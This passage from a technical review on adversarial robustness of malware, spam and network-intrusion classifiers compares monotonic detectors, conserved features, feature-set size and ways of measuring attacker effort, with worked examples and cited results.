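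L(δ) ≥ 0 for every recorded δ

A monotonic neural network then computes the score from the output of L. If an attacker applies several changes in a row, the features move by δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δ_n. Because L is linear, its output moves by L(δ₁) + L(δ₂) + … + L(δ_n). This sum cannot be negative, so the score cannot fall.

This is a proof only if the designer knows every possible δ and each transformation has the same effect on every program. In practice, ERDALT learned from the same 1,033 examples. Gimenez and colleagues tested its two parts separately on EMBER.

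| Linear layer | Monotonic network | AUC | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 91.6% | 82.0% |
| Yes | No | 94.3% | 91.0% |
| No | Yes | 87.4% | 71.5% |
| Yes | Yes | 93.0% | 96.0% |

The monotonic network made things worse until the linear layer gave it suitable features, and the two together were more robust than either alone. Ordinary adversarial training of tree-based models achieved similar robustness, about 95%, with no loss of AUC, so ERDALT's advantage is a structure that is easier to explain rather than greater robustness.

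### Eight features against eight

Holding the number of features fixed separates the effect of which features a detector uses from the effect of how many it uses. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this with detectors of malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They call a feature conserved if changing it alone would break the file's malicious function. They suggest that the presence of a link or an attachment might be a conserved feature for a spam filter.

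The main attack used by Tong and colleagues inserts, deletes and swaps parts of a PDF, and runs each version in a sandbox to check that it still does harm. SL2013, a detector with 6,087 yes-or-no features that record a file's structure, resisted the attack on 16% of 100 malicious files. Tong and colleagues then trained two classifiers on eight of SL2013's features each. One used the eight conserved features and resisted the attack on every file. The other used eight features that a Lasso-type penalty had selected for accuracy. Only three of those were conserved, and the classifier's robustness was poor, so the difference came from the kind of feature rather than the number.

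A statistical method misses conserved features because they need not be good predictors. Many malicious PDFs name no author, for example, so a missing name is a useful sign, but attackers can add one. Conversely, harmless files may need some of the same structures as malicious ones, so conserved features can be weak signs. This made the classifier with eight conserved features less accurate. At a setting where it raised false alarms on 4% of harmless files, it missed 11% of malicious ones.

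Results from the other detectors don't support the idea that smaller feature sets are safer. Hidost, a revision of SL2013 that merges equivalent features and has only 961, resisted the attack on 2% of the files. A third detector, with 135 features, did the same when it used their numerical values. When it recorded only whether each value was zero, it resisted on all 100 files. Tong and colleagues were surprised that the encoding of the same 135 features made such a large difference against this attack.

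They kept the other features too and retrained each detector on simulated attacks. In one version the simulated attacker could change any feature, and in the other it could change any except the conserved ones.

| Detector | Before retraining | Attacker changes any feature | Attacker can't change conserved features |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013, 6,087 features | 16% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost, 961 features | 2% | 70% | 100% |

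The figures are again the share of files on which the detector withstood the attack. Retraining probably works better with the restriction because the classifier is no longer trained against attacks that would break the malware, and can learn to rely on the features the attacker can't change. Retraining without the restriction also reduced accuracy on normal files more.

### A hundred thousand features

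The best evidence on whether a very large feature set can be safe comes from Android malware. In *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) studied detectors that represent an app as a set of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the system functions it calls. Most such detectors use only strings from a fixed list, often of 10,000. In the study's data, 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year, so a fixed list soon misses many new strings.

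Their detector, MalSets, borrows from multiple-instance learning, in which a collection counts as positive if at least one of its members does. A general text encoder first turns each string into a list of numbers, even if the string is new. A small neural network then converts that list into 200 non-negative numbers, called channels. For each channel, MalSets keeps the highest value that any string in the app produces. If S is the set of strings and h_j(s) is the value of channel j for string s, the pooled value is

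r_j(S) = max over s in S of h_j(s)

The score is a weighted sum of these 200 maxima, with no negative weights. Adding a string can raise a maximum but not lower it, so it cannot lower the score. An ordinary linear classifier adds up the evidence from all the strings, so enough harmless strings can outweigh the malicious ones.

Even if a detector takes the maximum value in each channel, adding words can still lower an email's score. Suppose a detector has two channels, and an email's maximum values are r₁ = 0.9 and r₂ = 0.3. If the score is 2r₁ − 2r₂ − 0.5, the email scores 0.7. If a spammer adds a word with the values 0.1 and 0.8, r₁ stays at 0.9 but r₂ rises to 0.8, and the score falls to −0.3. Preventing this requires banning negative weights in the final step.

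Herzog and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2021 and updated them every month with 400 newly labelled apps. They reported results for the 30 months to the end of 2024. They simulated five attackers that could add up to 100 fragments of harmless code to each malicious app. The strongest attacker had complete knowledge of the model.

None of the five attacks evaded MalSets, which bans negative weights. Its F1 score was 38.4 out of 100 with or without an attack. Without the ban, the same detector scored 48.1 on unaltered apps, higher than any of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, but only 2.3 under the strongest attack. Even the scores without an attack are low, partly because only about a tenth of the apps were malicious and malware changed over the test period.

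The version without the ban can test the claim that every added feature gives the attacker another way to evade the detector. When Herzog and colleagues let it read all strings instead of 10,000, the number of distinct code fragments that could affect it more than doubled, from 3,143 to 7,694, yet four of the five attacks succeeded less often. The success rate of one that adds random fragments and keeps those that lower the score fell from 86.4% to 71.0%. The strongest attack still succeeded 96.5% of the time, down from 97.1%, so the extra features didn't make evasion easier, but they didn't make the detector safe.

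For the monotonic detectors, they also tried a fixed list of 100,000 strings. The table gives the F1 scores on unaltered apps.

| Monotonic detector | 10,000 strings | 100,000 strings | All strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 23.6 | 20.4 | – |
| Neural network | 13.1 | 16.7 | – |
| Boosted trees | 23.9 | 28.2 | – |
| Maximum of channels, without text encoder | 36.9 | 40.5 | – |
| Maximum of channels, with text encoder | 35.0 | 38.6 | 38.4 (MalSets) |

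Every entry has an evasion rate of zero, because the proof applies to any number of features. Using ten times as many features improved every detector except the linear one, without making evasion easier for attackers who can only add features. A large feature set can therefore be safe if the attacker's changes are all in the same direction.

Monotonic detectors in particular benefit from more features, because they otherwise struggle to separate malicious inputs from legitimate ones that contain the same features. Suppose a filter counts only the words "free" and "meeting", and a scam contains "free" while a legitimate email contains both. An ordinary filter can block the scam and pass the legitimate email because "meeting" lowers the email's score. A monotonic filter must score the email at least as high as the scam, so it can't block the scam without also blocking the email. If the filter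 also counts "transfer", which occurs only in the scam, it can tell them apart. Herzog and colleagues report that 32% of the malware posed this kind of problem with 10,000 strings, 14% with 100,000, and 3% with all of them.

### The loss of accuracy

Even so, the guarantee lowered MalSets' F1 score by about a fifth, and the older methods lost more. They all lose performance because a monotonic classifier ignores evidence that an input is harmless, whether or not an attacker planted it. If few attackers add harmless content, the designer accepts this loss for little benefit.

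Retraining can also narrow the gap. When Herzog and colleagues let attacked apps into the monthly updates, the version of their detector that allowed negative weights recovered to an F1 of 36.7, close to MalSets' 38.4. The score fell back to 30.3 when the attacker also made the apps look harmless enough to avoid being picked for labelling.

Microsoft deployed its first monotonic models in late 2018. It avoids choosing between them and ordinary models by running both and combining the results. The company says the monotonic models detect less malware overall but catch some that the ordinary ones miss, and that one of them blocks malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies such models to a log of what a program does as it runs. New lines in the log cannot make the program look less suspicious, so the detector never has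 to withdraw a warning.

Banning negative weights can also worsen detection without guaranteeing robustness to added content. Herzog and colleagues banned them from only the last layer of an ordinary neural network. Its F1 dropped from 37.5 to 17.5, and the strongest attack still succeeded every time, because added strings could lower the values that reached that layer. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports the same problem in a two-part detector, which became fully robust to added harmless code only when neither part had negative weights. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) removed negative weights from a network that reads a file's raw bytes. Its designers expected the network to be immune to appended data, but according to *Mal2GCN*, later studies evaded it that way.

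### When the list goes out of date

The guarantee also depends on assumptions about what attackers cannot do, and attackers may learn to do those things. Incer and colleagues assumed that malware writers could not get a trusted signature. Microsoft describes several families of malware that had one, often because the attackers had impersonated a real company to obtain a certificate. LockerGoga, ransomware used against industrial firms in early 2019, also had a valid certificate. Incer and colleagues partly allowed for this by trusting only well-known signers that had signed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in their data. Microsoft's monotonic models ignore certificates, which is safer but discards more information.

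Conserved features can also fail. Tong and colleagues built an attack that used a bug in how one detector read PDF files to hide the features they had identified as conserved. A classifier that used only those features failed on every file, while one they had retrained on all 135 features, with the conserved ones held fixed, still withstood the attack on 98%. Relying entirely on a few features that seem impossible to change is therefore risky, and the other features can still help detect attacks if an attacker finds a way to change those few.

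Herzog and colleagues exclude attackers who remove or disguise malicious strings, though they acknowledge that this is feasible. MalSets has no guarantee against such attackers, and its perfect record covers only additions. Whether an attacker can remove the telltale parts of a program without breaking it depends on the program.

### Control over a few directions can be enough

If a designer can't make every permitted change harmless, limiting the attacker to a small share of the features may give little protection. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, cite an attack on photographs that succeeded more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen input values out of about 150,000.

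Their theory concerns an attacker who can move an input in only k of its d dimensions. These need not be k separate features, since a dimension can also be a fixed combination of many. For a linear classifier, the L2 cost of reaching the boundary becomes

m / ‖Π_V w‖₂

where V is the set of permitted directions and Π_V w is the part of the weight vector that lies within it. This is the earlier formula with Π_V w in place of w_S. If V is random, Π_V w has about √(k/d) times the length of w, so the attacker has to move the input about √(d/k) times as far.

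That factor grows slowly as the attacker loses dimensions. With 10,000 dimensions, an attacker who controls a random 100 needs a change only ten times as long as one who controls them all. In an example with normally distributed data, Dohmatob and colleagues calculate that the attacker with 100 dimensions can move at least 68% of the inputs on one side of the boundary across it with a change of length 10, when a typical input has a length of 100. They prove similar results for some neural networks, but not for fully trained ones. Their experiments with trained networks did agree with the predictions, though.

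This is a serious objection to any defence that only reduces the number of features the attacker controls. It does not apply to the monotonic guarantee, because the theory assumes the attacker can move both ways along each permitted direction. An attacker who can only raise features cannot lower a monotonic score.

The same theory also explains why some restrictions work much better than others. The formula depends on how closely the permitted directions line up with the weights, and k matters only because a larger random set of directions tends to line up better. A single direction can be enough if it is the right one, and Dohmatob and colleagues confirmed this by finding one that fooled their networks on many different inputs. If the permitted directions are all at right angles to the weights of a linear classifier, the attacker can move the input any distance along them without changing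 the score.

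## How the attacker's effort should be measured

The dispute over feature sets is partly about how to measure the attacker's change, and it is far from settled. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) still calls the effect of feature reduction on robustness insufficiently explored.

### One strong feature and many weak ones

Suppose that one strong feature averages +2 in malicious inputs and −2 in legitimate ones. There are also k weak features, each averaging +0.1 in malicious inputs and −0.1 in legitimate ones. All the features vary independently around these averages with a variance of 1. The classifier is linear, and each weight equals the feature's average in malicious inputs, which is the most accurate choice for such data if both classes are equally common:

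g(x) = 2x₁ + 0.1(x₂ + … + x_{k+1})

A typical malicious input, with every feature at its average, scores m = 4 + 0.01k. The variance of the score is the sum of the squared weights, which is also 4 + 0.01k. Malicious scores therefore average √(4 + 0.01k) standard deviations above zero, which determines the accuracy. The dual-norm formula gives the effort needed for evasion by dividing m by the sum of the weights if effort is measured in L-infinity, by their Euclidean length if it is measured in L2, or by the largest weight if it is measured in L1.

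| | No weak features | 100 weak features | 400 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Score of a typical malicious input | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| L-infinity cost | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| L2 cost | 2.0 | 2.24 | 2.83 |
| L1 cost | 2.0 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Adding weak features makes evasion about ten times easier under L-infinity and twice as hard under L1. An attacker with an L-infinity budget can move all 400 weak features by 0.19 each, which lowers the score by 7.6, while moving the strong feature by the same amount lowers it by only 0.4. An attacker with an L1 budget, which limits the sum of the changes, moves only the strong feature, so the weak ones just raise the starting score.

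The same reversal appears if one fixes the attacker's budget and calculates the share of malicious inputs that the classifier still detects.

| Attacker's budget | No weak features | 100 weak features | 400 weak features |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.2 | 96.4% | 87.8% | 44.4% |
| L2, 1 | 84.1% | 89.2% | 96.6% |
| L1, 1 | 84.1% | 91.0% | 98.3% |

Measuring effort by the number of changed features gives a result closer to L1's, if the attacker can move each feature no further than the other class's average. Under that limit, changing the strong feature is enough with 0 or 100 weak features, but with 400 the attacker must also change a second feature.

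These results assume that the attacker can change every feature. If the attacker can't change the strong feature, evasion is impossible without weak features, but with 100 of them it takes an L2 change of 5. The required change falls to 4 with 400 weak features, then rises again, reaching 5 with 1,600, because the starting score eventually grows faster than the attacker's leverage. If the attacker can change only the strong feature, the required change is m/2 under all three measures, and every added weak feature makes evasion harder.

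### Which feature counts as robust

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses a similar model to argue that accuracy and robustness can conflict. Its strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label, say, 95% of the time. Each of d weak features has a variance of 1 and averages η in the direction of the label. If η is at least 3/√d, a classifier that averages the weak features is more than 99% accurate. But an attacker who shifts each weak feature by 2η makes them look as if they came from the other class, and accuracy drops below 1%.

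Every other classifier has the same problem. If a classifier mislabels a share e of unaltered inputs, its accuracy under this attack is at most e·p/(1 − p). When p is 95%, that limit is 19% for a classifier that is 99% accurate without an attack, and 76% for one that is 96% accurate.

The theorem applies to an L-infinity attacker whose budget is too small to flip the strong feature. Under L2, with η = 3/√d, shifting every weak feature by 2η is a change of length 6, whereas flipping the strong feature from +1 to −1 is a change of length 2. An attacker limited by L2 distance would therefore target the strong feature, which Tsipras and colleagues call robust.

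They also tested the idea on real images, with linear classifiers that distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training on all the pixels gave 92.1% accuracy, which fell to 15.0% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ranked the pixels by correlation with the label and trained on only the highest-ranked ones. As they added pixels with weaker correlations, accuracy rose and robustness fell. With few pixels, ordinary training gave better robustness than adversarial training did.

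This is good evidence for using a restricted set of features, but only against L-infinity attacks. As a rough rule, Tsipras and colleagues expect a feature to help against a budget of ε only if its correlation with the label is at least ε. In the worked example, the weak features have a correlation of 0.1, so they do more harm than good against any L-infinity budget above 0.1.

*Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) adds features that the attacker cannot change to the same model. If those features together predict the label with probability p′, p′ replaces p in the bound. For a classifier with 99% standard accuracy, increasing this probability from 95% to 99% raises the upper bound on robust accuracy from 19% to 99%. A few fixed features can therefore remove most of the conflict between accuracy and robustness, even under L-infinity.

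### Dividing by the number of features

Bao and colleagues say that they "empirically disprove" the idea that feature selection weakens security, which the spam experiments with large and small dictionaries had supported. They object that those experiments compared the total change an attacker had to make. The same total is a larger share of a small input than of a large one, so they divide it by the largest change possible. For f features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, this gives

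normalised cost = cost of evasion / f^(1/p)

where p is 1, 2 or infinity, according to the norm. The divisor is f for L1, √f for L2 and 1 for L-infinity.

They trained logistic regression on three datasets: images of handwritten 7s and 9s with 784 pixels, 1,770 programs described by how often they made each of 232 system calls (about half of the programs were ransomware), and about 12,000 PDF files described by 114 keywords. A Lasso penalty of varying strength set the number of features. For each input, they searched for the smallest successful change by an attacker with perfect knowledge. This is what happened when they cut the digits from 784 pixels to 10:

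| Cost | Divisor before and after | Total cost | Normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 784, 10 | fell to about a third | rose 4 times |
| L2 | 28, 3.2 | fell somewhat | rose 7 times |
| L-infinity | 1, 1 | rose 10 times | rose 10 times |

The total L-infinity figure follows from the normalised one, because the divisor is 1. One sentence in the paper contradicts it, stating that the raw L-infinity cost decreases as features are removed. That must be a slip, since the next paragraph describes L-infinity as showing the opposite effect to the other two. The L1 figures are also inconsistent with each other. The divisor shrinks 78-fold, so if the total fell to a third, the normalised cost should have risen 26-fold. A rise of only 4-fold would require the total to fall to a twentieth. At least one number is wrong, but either way the total falls and the normalised cost rises.

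These results agree with the earlier ones if the attacker's effort is measured by the total change. Feature selection greatly reduced the total change needed for L1 attacks, and the smallest feature set slightly reduced it for L2 attacks. The two sides disagree about whether to divide that total.

The gain in normalised cost came with some loss of accuracy. To compare the two, Bao and colleagues averaged the three normalised costs into a single security score.

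| Dataset | Features kept | Security score, relative to all features | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 100 of 784 | about 2 times | about 1.5% |
| Digits | 10 of 784 | 5 times | about 4.5% |
| Ransomware | 50 of 232 | 2 times | very little |
| Ransomware | 10 of 232 | about 3.5 times | about 6% |
| PDF files | 10 of 114 | about 1.7 times | 0.3% |

The score gives most weight to L-infinity because, for any change, the L-infinity size is at least as large as the L2 size divided by √f, which is at least as large as the L1 size divided by f. L-infinity is also the measure that favours restricted sets even without normalisation.

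Bao and colleagues also give a reason to expect feature selection to help, however the attacker's effort is measured. They drew ten points from each of two classes that differed in one feature and had the same distribution in a second. A support vector machine trained on both features tilted its boundary to fit chance variation in the second, while one trained on the first feature alone came much closer to the ideal boundary. An attacker can exploit the gap between the learned and ideal boundaries. This argument supports dropping irrelevant features when training data are scarce, but not dropping informative ones.

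### Testing the normalisation

The five-word spam filter blocks an email that contains "winner" and "free" until the spammer removes both words. Two changes out of a possible five give a normalised L1 distance of 0.4. If the filter gains 95 more words with weights too close to zero to matter in practice, the spammer still removes the same two words, but the normalised distance falls to 0.02. This measure therefore makes the filter look twenty times easier to evade.

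This matters in practice because somebody has to decide when a weight is small enough to ignore. The software that Bao and colleagues used left tiny weights where Lasso should have produced exact zeros, so they deleted every weight below 0.01, or below 0.1 for the PDF files. A different cutoff would have changed f, and therefore the normalised cost, but would have barely changed the classifier.

The majority vote gives an equally odd result. An attacker has to flip 6 of 10 unanimous features (60%) or 51 of 100 (51%), so the vote that takes 45 more flips to overturn appears less secure. In the worked example, dividing by the same factors reverses the L2 and L1 results. With 0, 100 and 400 weak features, the L2 distance falls from 2.0 to 0.22 to 0.14 instead of rising.

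The scaling comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who used it to keep the typical change per pixel constant across images of different sizes. It also keeps the ratio between the Euclidean lengths of the image and the change constant, which they thought might correspond to a fixed threshold of human perception. This ratio makes sense for images because a larger picture contains more light as well as more pixels.

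A larger dictionary is different because most of the added words are absent from any given email. If an email contains 80 words from a 1,000-word dictionary and 100 from a 20,000-word dictionary, switching to the larger one increases the length of the email's feature vector by about 12%, while the L2 divisor grows 4.5 times.

Some adjustment for the number of features can still be reasonable. Zhang and colleagues, who count changed words, note that their average may depend on the number of features, and suggest rescaling the weight they give to security when comparing feature sets of different sizes. This rescaling helps balance security against accuracy, but it doesn't change how hard an attack is.

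### A defender who looks for unusual inputs

A better argument for dividing, from Bao and colleagues, is that a change spread thinly over many features is harder to notice. If a defender screens for odd-looking inputs before classifying them, the attacker wants to avoid standing out as well as keep the total change small.

To test this, they used the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of how far apart two groups of inputs are. Their version rescales each input so that its values add up to 1, averages each group, and takes the squared distance between the averages. They compared altered inputs with unaltered training inputs. As a baseline, they compared unaltered test inputs with the same training inputs.

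As the number of features fell, the MMD of the altered inputs rose steeply, and the baseline rose at about the same rate. At every size, altered inputs scored 10 to 100 times higher than the baseline, and the ratio stayed roughly constant. Bao and colleagues take the rise in the altered inputs' MMD as proof that attacks become easier to detect. But a detector has to distinguish attacks from ordinary variation, so a constant ratio is no evidence that detection gets easier.

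The rescaling probably explains much of the rise. Since the values have to add up to 1, each is larger when there are fewer of them. Suppose all features have the same value in one group, while in the second group half are 10% higher and half are 10% lower. The squared distance between the groups is then 0.01/f, where f is the number of features. It is about 78 times as large for 10 features as for 784, even though the proportional difference is the same.

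Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues found a related problem with other versions of MMD in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014). They held the total Euclidean shift between two groups constant, which kept the groups equally distinguishable in principle, and added dimensions in which the groups did not differ. The MMD shrank towards zero, in the best case in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Its size therefore can't be compared directly between feature sets.

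However, Reddi and colleagues also found that tests based on MMD miss more differences as dimensions are added. For the digits, the total L2 perturbation was nearly the same for all but the smallest feature set, which is close to the situation they simulated. A defender who uses such a test may well find attacks easier to spot with fewer features, so the conclusion is plausible, even though the published test doesn't establish it.

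*Minimax estimation of linear and quadratic functionals on sparsity classes* (2015) quantifies this in an idealised case, where a single input has d features that each carry independent noise of the same size. If someone shifts the input in an unknown direction, the smallest L2 shift that any test can reliably detect grows as the fourth root of d. From 10 to 784 features, it roughly triples, while the divisor √f grows almost ninefold. If Bao and colleagues had divided by the fourth root, the L2 shift for the digits would have risen about 2.4 times instead of 7.

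If an attacker makes one large change to a single unknown feature, the same theory predicts that the smallest detectable change grows only as √log(1 + d), or by a factor of about 1.7 between 10 and 784 features. The divisor in the L1 normalisation grows by a factor of about 78 over the same range. Pixels and system calls are not independent, so these factors are only a guide, but they suggest that dividing by f^(1/p) overcorrects even for the defender it suits best.

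A designer can also choose the detector's features separately from the classifier's. The detector can use 50 words, or 20,000, even if the classifier was trained on 500. The attacks in this test aimed only to fool the classifier, although Bao and colleagues cite work showing that attackers can get past most detectors by targeting them.

### Words, pixels and flows

For spam, the number of changed words is a sensible first measure. Each change takes the spammer some effort or loses part of the message, however many other words the filter counts, so the normalised cost is the wrong measure here. A better measure would give more weight to words that the scam needs and less to words with easy substitutes, as Li and Vorobeychik's does.

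L-infinity is best suited to measuring effort when the features are image pixels. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should ignore changes below that precision, however many pixels they affect. A computer can also alter a million pixels almost as easily as ten. An attacker who wants an image to look untouched therefore cares about the change per pixel, and a normalised L2 cost is also reasonable.

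Even for images, these norms only roughly match what people see. Shifting or rotating a picture slightly is almost invisible but produces a large distance under any of them, as *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes, while erasing a few important edges produces a small one. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers it examined used such norms. About half of those did so because earlier papers had, and none of the rest offered evidence that the norms match human perception. Based on its own tests with people, the paper cautioned against using these norms to define a small change.

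Network flows fit neither pattern, because a flow record mixes durations, packet counts and categories such as the protocol, and no human inspects it for visible changes. Ben-Tov and colleagues standardise each feature before taking the largest change, which makes features on different scales comparable but doesn't make the changes equally hard. Waiting longer between packets slows the attacker down, and one such delay can alter the duration, the packet rate and the average interval together, which L0 would count as three changes.

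*Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness* (Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso, 2022) proposes adding up what each change costs the attacker, in money if possible. Its example is a fraud detector that uses the amount of a payment and the type of phone that sent it. Switching from an Android phone to an iPhone has a price, even though it makes little sense to ask whether the change is small. Raising a feature can cost a different amount from lowering it, and an impossible change has an infinite cost, so the measure also covers the attackers in the monotonic guarantee, who can change features in only one direction.

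Differences in price between features can reverse the result again. If changing feature i by one unit costs cᵢ, the minimum cost of evading a linear classifier is m divided by the largest value of |wᵢ|/cᵢ. In the worked example, suppose the strong feature costs $100 per unit and each weak one costs $1. Evasion then costs $200 with no weak features, $50 with 100 and $80 with 400. The cost falls at first because the first 100 weak features give the attacker a cheaper alternative to the strong one. It then rises because the next 300 raise the starting score without adding a cheaper option. With equal prices, as in the L1 row of the first table, the cost rises steadily as weak features are added.

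According to elShehaby and Matrawy, more input features give attackers more room to spread their changes. This is an advantage when effort is measured by L-infinity. If effort instead depends on how hard each feature is to change, the extra features help only if some of them are easy to change.

Kireev and colleagues also account for what the attacker gains. A fraudster will spend more to get a $2,000 payment through than a $200 one, so the average cost of evasion can be high while the most damaging attacks remain profitable. In their experiments, defences that treated every attack as equally valuable could weaken protection against attackers who cared about profit. The designer seldom knows the attacker's exact costs, but a lower bound is enough, because a classifier that resists attacks at the estimated costs will also resist them at higher costs.

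## Whether changes in feature space can be made in real inputs

Most calculations so far measure the difficulty of evasion as a distance between feature vectors, but an attacker has to send a real object. An attacker who knows that a vector x′ would evade the classifier still needs to find an object z′ for which φ(z′) = x′. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

How hard it is to make a feature change in a real input depends on φ, the mapping from objects to vectors. An attacker can set the pixels of a digital image almost directly. With a bag of words, a spammer needs only one sensible email that has the right vector, but there may be no working program or network flow with the vector an attacker wants. For programs, φ also changes in jumps, so the attacker can't follow the gradient of the score back to the program. They have to try changes to the program itself, with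 the gradient as a rough guide at best.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack exists only if a feature-space attack does, because the feature vector of any altered object that evades the classifier is itself a successful feature-space attack. Under a given distance measure, the smallest change that evades the classifier in feature space is therefore no larger than the smallest one a real edit can produce, and it may be smaller. This assumes that the researcher allows every feature change that a real edit could produce. A feature-space attack also guarantees a real one if each permitted feature vector can result from a valid edit, which is roughly true of pixels. If this is true for only some of the features, the attacker can limit the search to those.

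### Four constraints

Pierazzi and colleagues sort the requirements on the altered object into four groups.

The first is the set of available transformations, meaning the edits the attacker can make. An attacker may be able to add content but not remove it, a limit that monotonic detectors rely on.

The second is preserved semantics, which means the altered object must still do what the attacker wants. Malware must still run, and a scam message must still ask for money. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so researchers instead check that both versions pass the same set of tests.

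The third is plausibility, which means that a person who inspects the object should find nothing odd about it. Checking this is hard to automate, and studies often ask human judges.

The last is robustness to preprocessing. A defender may clean the input before computing the features, for instance by filtering noise from a recording or deleting program code that never runs. If A is the cleaning step and z′ the altered object, the attack is certain to survive if cleaning leaves the object unchanged, so that A(z′) = z′. A feature that looks easy to change may be useless to the attacker if cleaning undoes the change.

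### Side effects

An edit that satisfies all four constraints usually changes more than the attacker intended. Pierazzi and colleagues call the unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η, so the altered object has the vector

φ(z′) = x + δ + η

where δ is the change the attacker wanted.

An email that contains "winner" but not "free" scores 1.5 on the five-word spam filter described earlier. The spammer has to keep "winner". Adding "meeting" and "invoice" would lower the score to −0.3, which is low enough to pass the filter. But the spammer has to put those words in a sentence, and "feel free to bring the invoice to our meeting" also adds "free". That raises the score to 1.2, and the filter blocks the email. A sentence with "meeting" and "invoice" but not "free", followed by the sign-off "regards", would have lowered the score to −1.0.

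Side effects can therefore help or hurt an attack that only just crosses the boundary, but they can't help one that has already reached the lowest score possible in feature space. In the example, that score is −1.0, reached when all three benign words have been added and only "free" is left to add. Side effects are also hard to predict, because the same edit can have different ones in different objects.

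Side effects also make the number of features changed a poor measure of the attacker's work. Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on two linear detectors of Android malware that used 10,000 features. One was an ordinary support vector machine, and the other capped its weights to spread them more evenly, much as Demontis and colleagues recommend. The simulated attacker knew both detectors completely and could only add content. The attack succeeded on every malicious app that the detectors had caught, except those on which the software crashed.

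Evading the hardened detector took more feature changes, but the altered apps differed little in size and other overall statistics from those that evaded the ordinary detector. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that distances in feature space overestimate how much protection the even weights give. One addition to an app can switch on many features, so changing 50 features may not take 50 times as much work as changing one.

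### Three features, two levers

Dependence between features can also limit the attacker. Suppose an intrusion detector records three features of each flow: the number of packets, the total number of bytes and the mean packet size. A flow of 100 packets and 50,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 500 bytes. An attacker who controls the traffic can choose the first two numbers, but those determine the third.

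The effect on the cost of evasion is easiest to see with logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction. Let p, t and s be the base-2 logarithms of the packet count, total bytes and mean size, so that adding 1 to any of them means doubling the original quantity. Then s = t − p. Suppose the classifier is

g = 1.0p − 0.5t + 0.5s + b

and the flow scores 1.0. According to the dual-norm formula, the L-infinity cost of reaching the boundary is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The attack lowers p by 0.5, raises t by 0.5 and lowers s by 0.5, which gives about 71 packets, 70,700 bytes and a mean of 354. No such flow exists, because 70,700 bytes in 71 packets make a mean of nearly 1,000.

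Substituting t − p for s gives the score of any real flow:

g = 0.5p + b

The total number of bytes does not affect the score, because its direct effect cancels its effect through the mean. To reach the boundary, the attacker has to lower p by 2, by cutting the flow to 25 packets. The smallest change possible in a real flow is therefore 2 in the L-infinity norm, four times the smallest change in feature space, and 2.45 in the L2 norm, three times the 0.82 needed in feature space. The attacker can influence all three features with nonzero weights, but only one of them, the packet count, can be used independently to change the score.

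With other weights, the dependence between p and s doesn't hinder the attacker. If the classifier is g = −1.0p + 1.0s + b, the smallest change in feature space that evades it raises p by 0.5 and lowers s by 0.5. The attacker can make both changes at once by sending the same 50,000 bytes in 141 packets.

In both cases, adding the mean to a detector that already has the other two features does not give the attacker another feature to change independently. Whatever weights training gives the three logarithms, some pair of weights on p and t alone produces the same score for every real flow. The mean can still help the designer, because a classifier with curved boundaries may learn more easily from it than from the other two features. In general, if software computes d features from k quantities that the attacker controls, the attacker can change at most k features independently, however large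 d is.

Encoding also inflates the number of features. Designers often split a category, such as a flow's protocol, into one yes-or-no feature per possible value. Ten protocols make ten features, but exactly one of them must be 1, so the attacker has a single choice. The 123 features in elShehaby and Matrawy's data include such columns. A count of features can therefore overstate what an attacker gains from the full set, although a few choices may be enough for evasion if they strongly affect the score.

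### Features that expose a contradiction

Some relations between features hold by definition. The monitor computes the mean packet size itself, so no real flow can have the wrong mean, and a check for wrong means would catch only feature vectors that researchers had edited directly. Other relations hold only when nobody is trying to evade detection, and in those cases an added feature can make evasion harder.

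Suppose a lender's model uses total debt as a feature, and an applicant who owes $30,000 reports $10,000. If the form also asks for mortgage debt and credit card debt, the applicant has to falsify at least one of those too, or the figures won't add up. If the lender gets the mortgage figure of $20,000 from a credit agency, the applicant can't change that feature. Whatever they say about the credit card, they then can't report a total below $20,000 without contradicting the mortgage figure.

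The lender benefits only if something checks the sum. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2025) describes such checks in industrial control systems, where sensor readings and machine settings have to obey physical relations. Operators use these relations as a second detector alongside the classifier, so an attack that fools the classifier may still set off an alarm.

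However, an attacker who knows the relations can try to satisfy them. Nishad and colleagues designed an attack that looks for the smallest L2 change that fools the classifier while satisfying a list of inequalities between features. The attacker knows the classifier and can set the features directly. They counted an attack as successful only if the altered input satisfied every inequality. Across data on loans, network traffic, medical diagnosis and industrial systems, the attack succeeded more often than the strongest earlier method, by 2.9 to 47.9 percentage points. Consistency checks give more protection when the attacker cannot change some of the related features, such as the mortgage figure.

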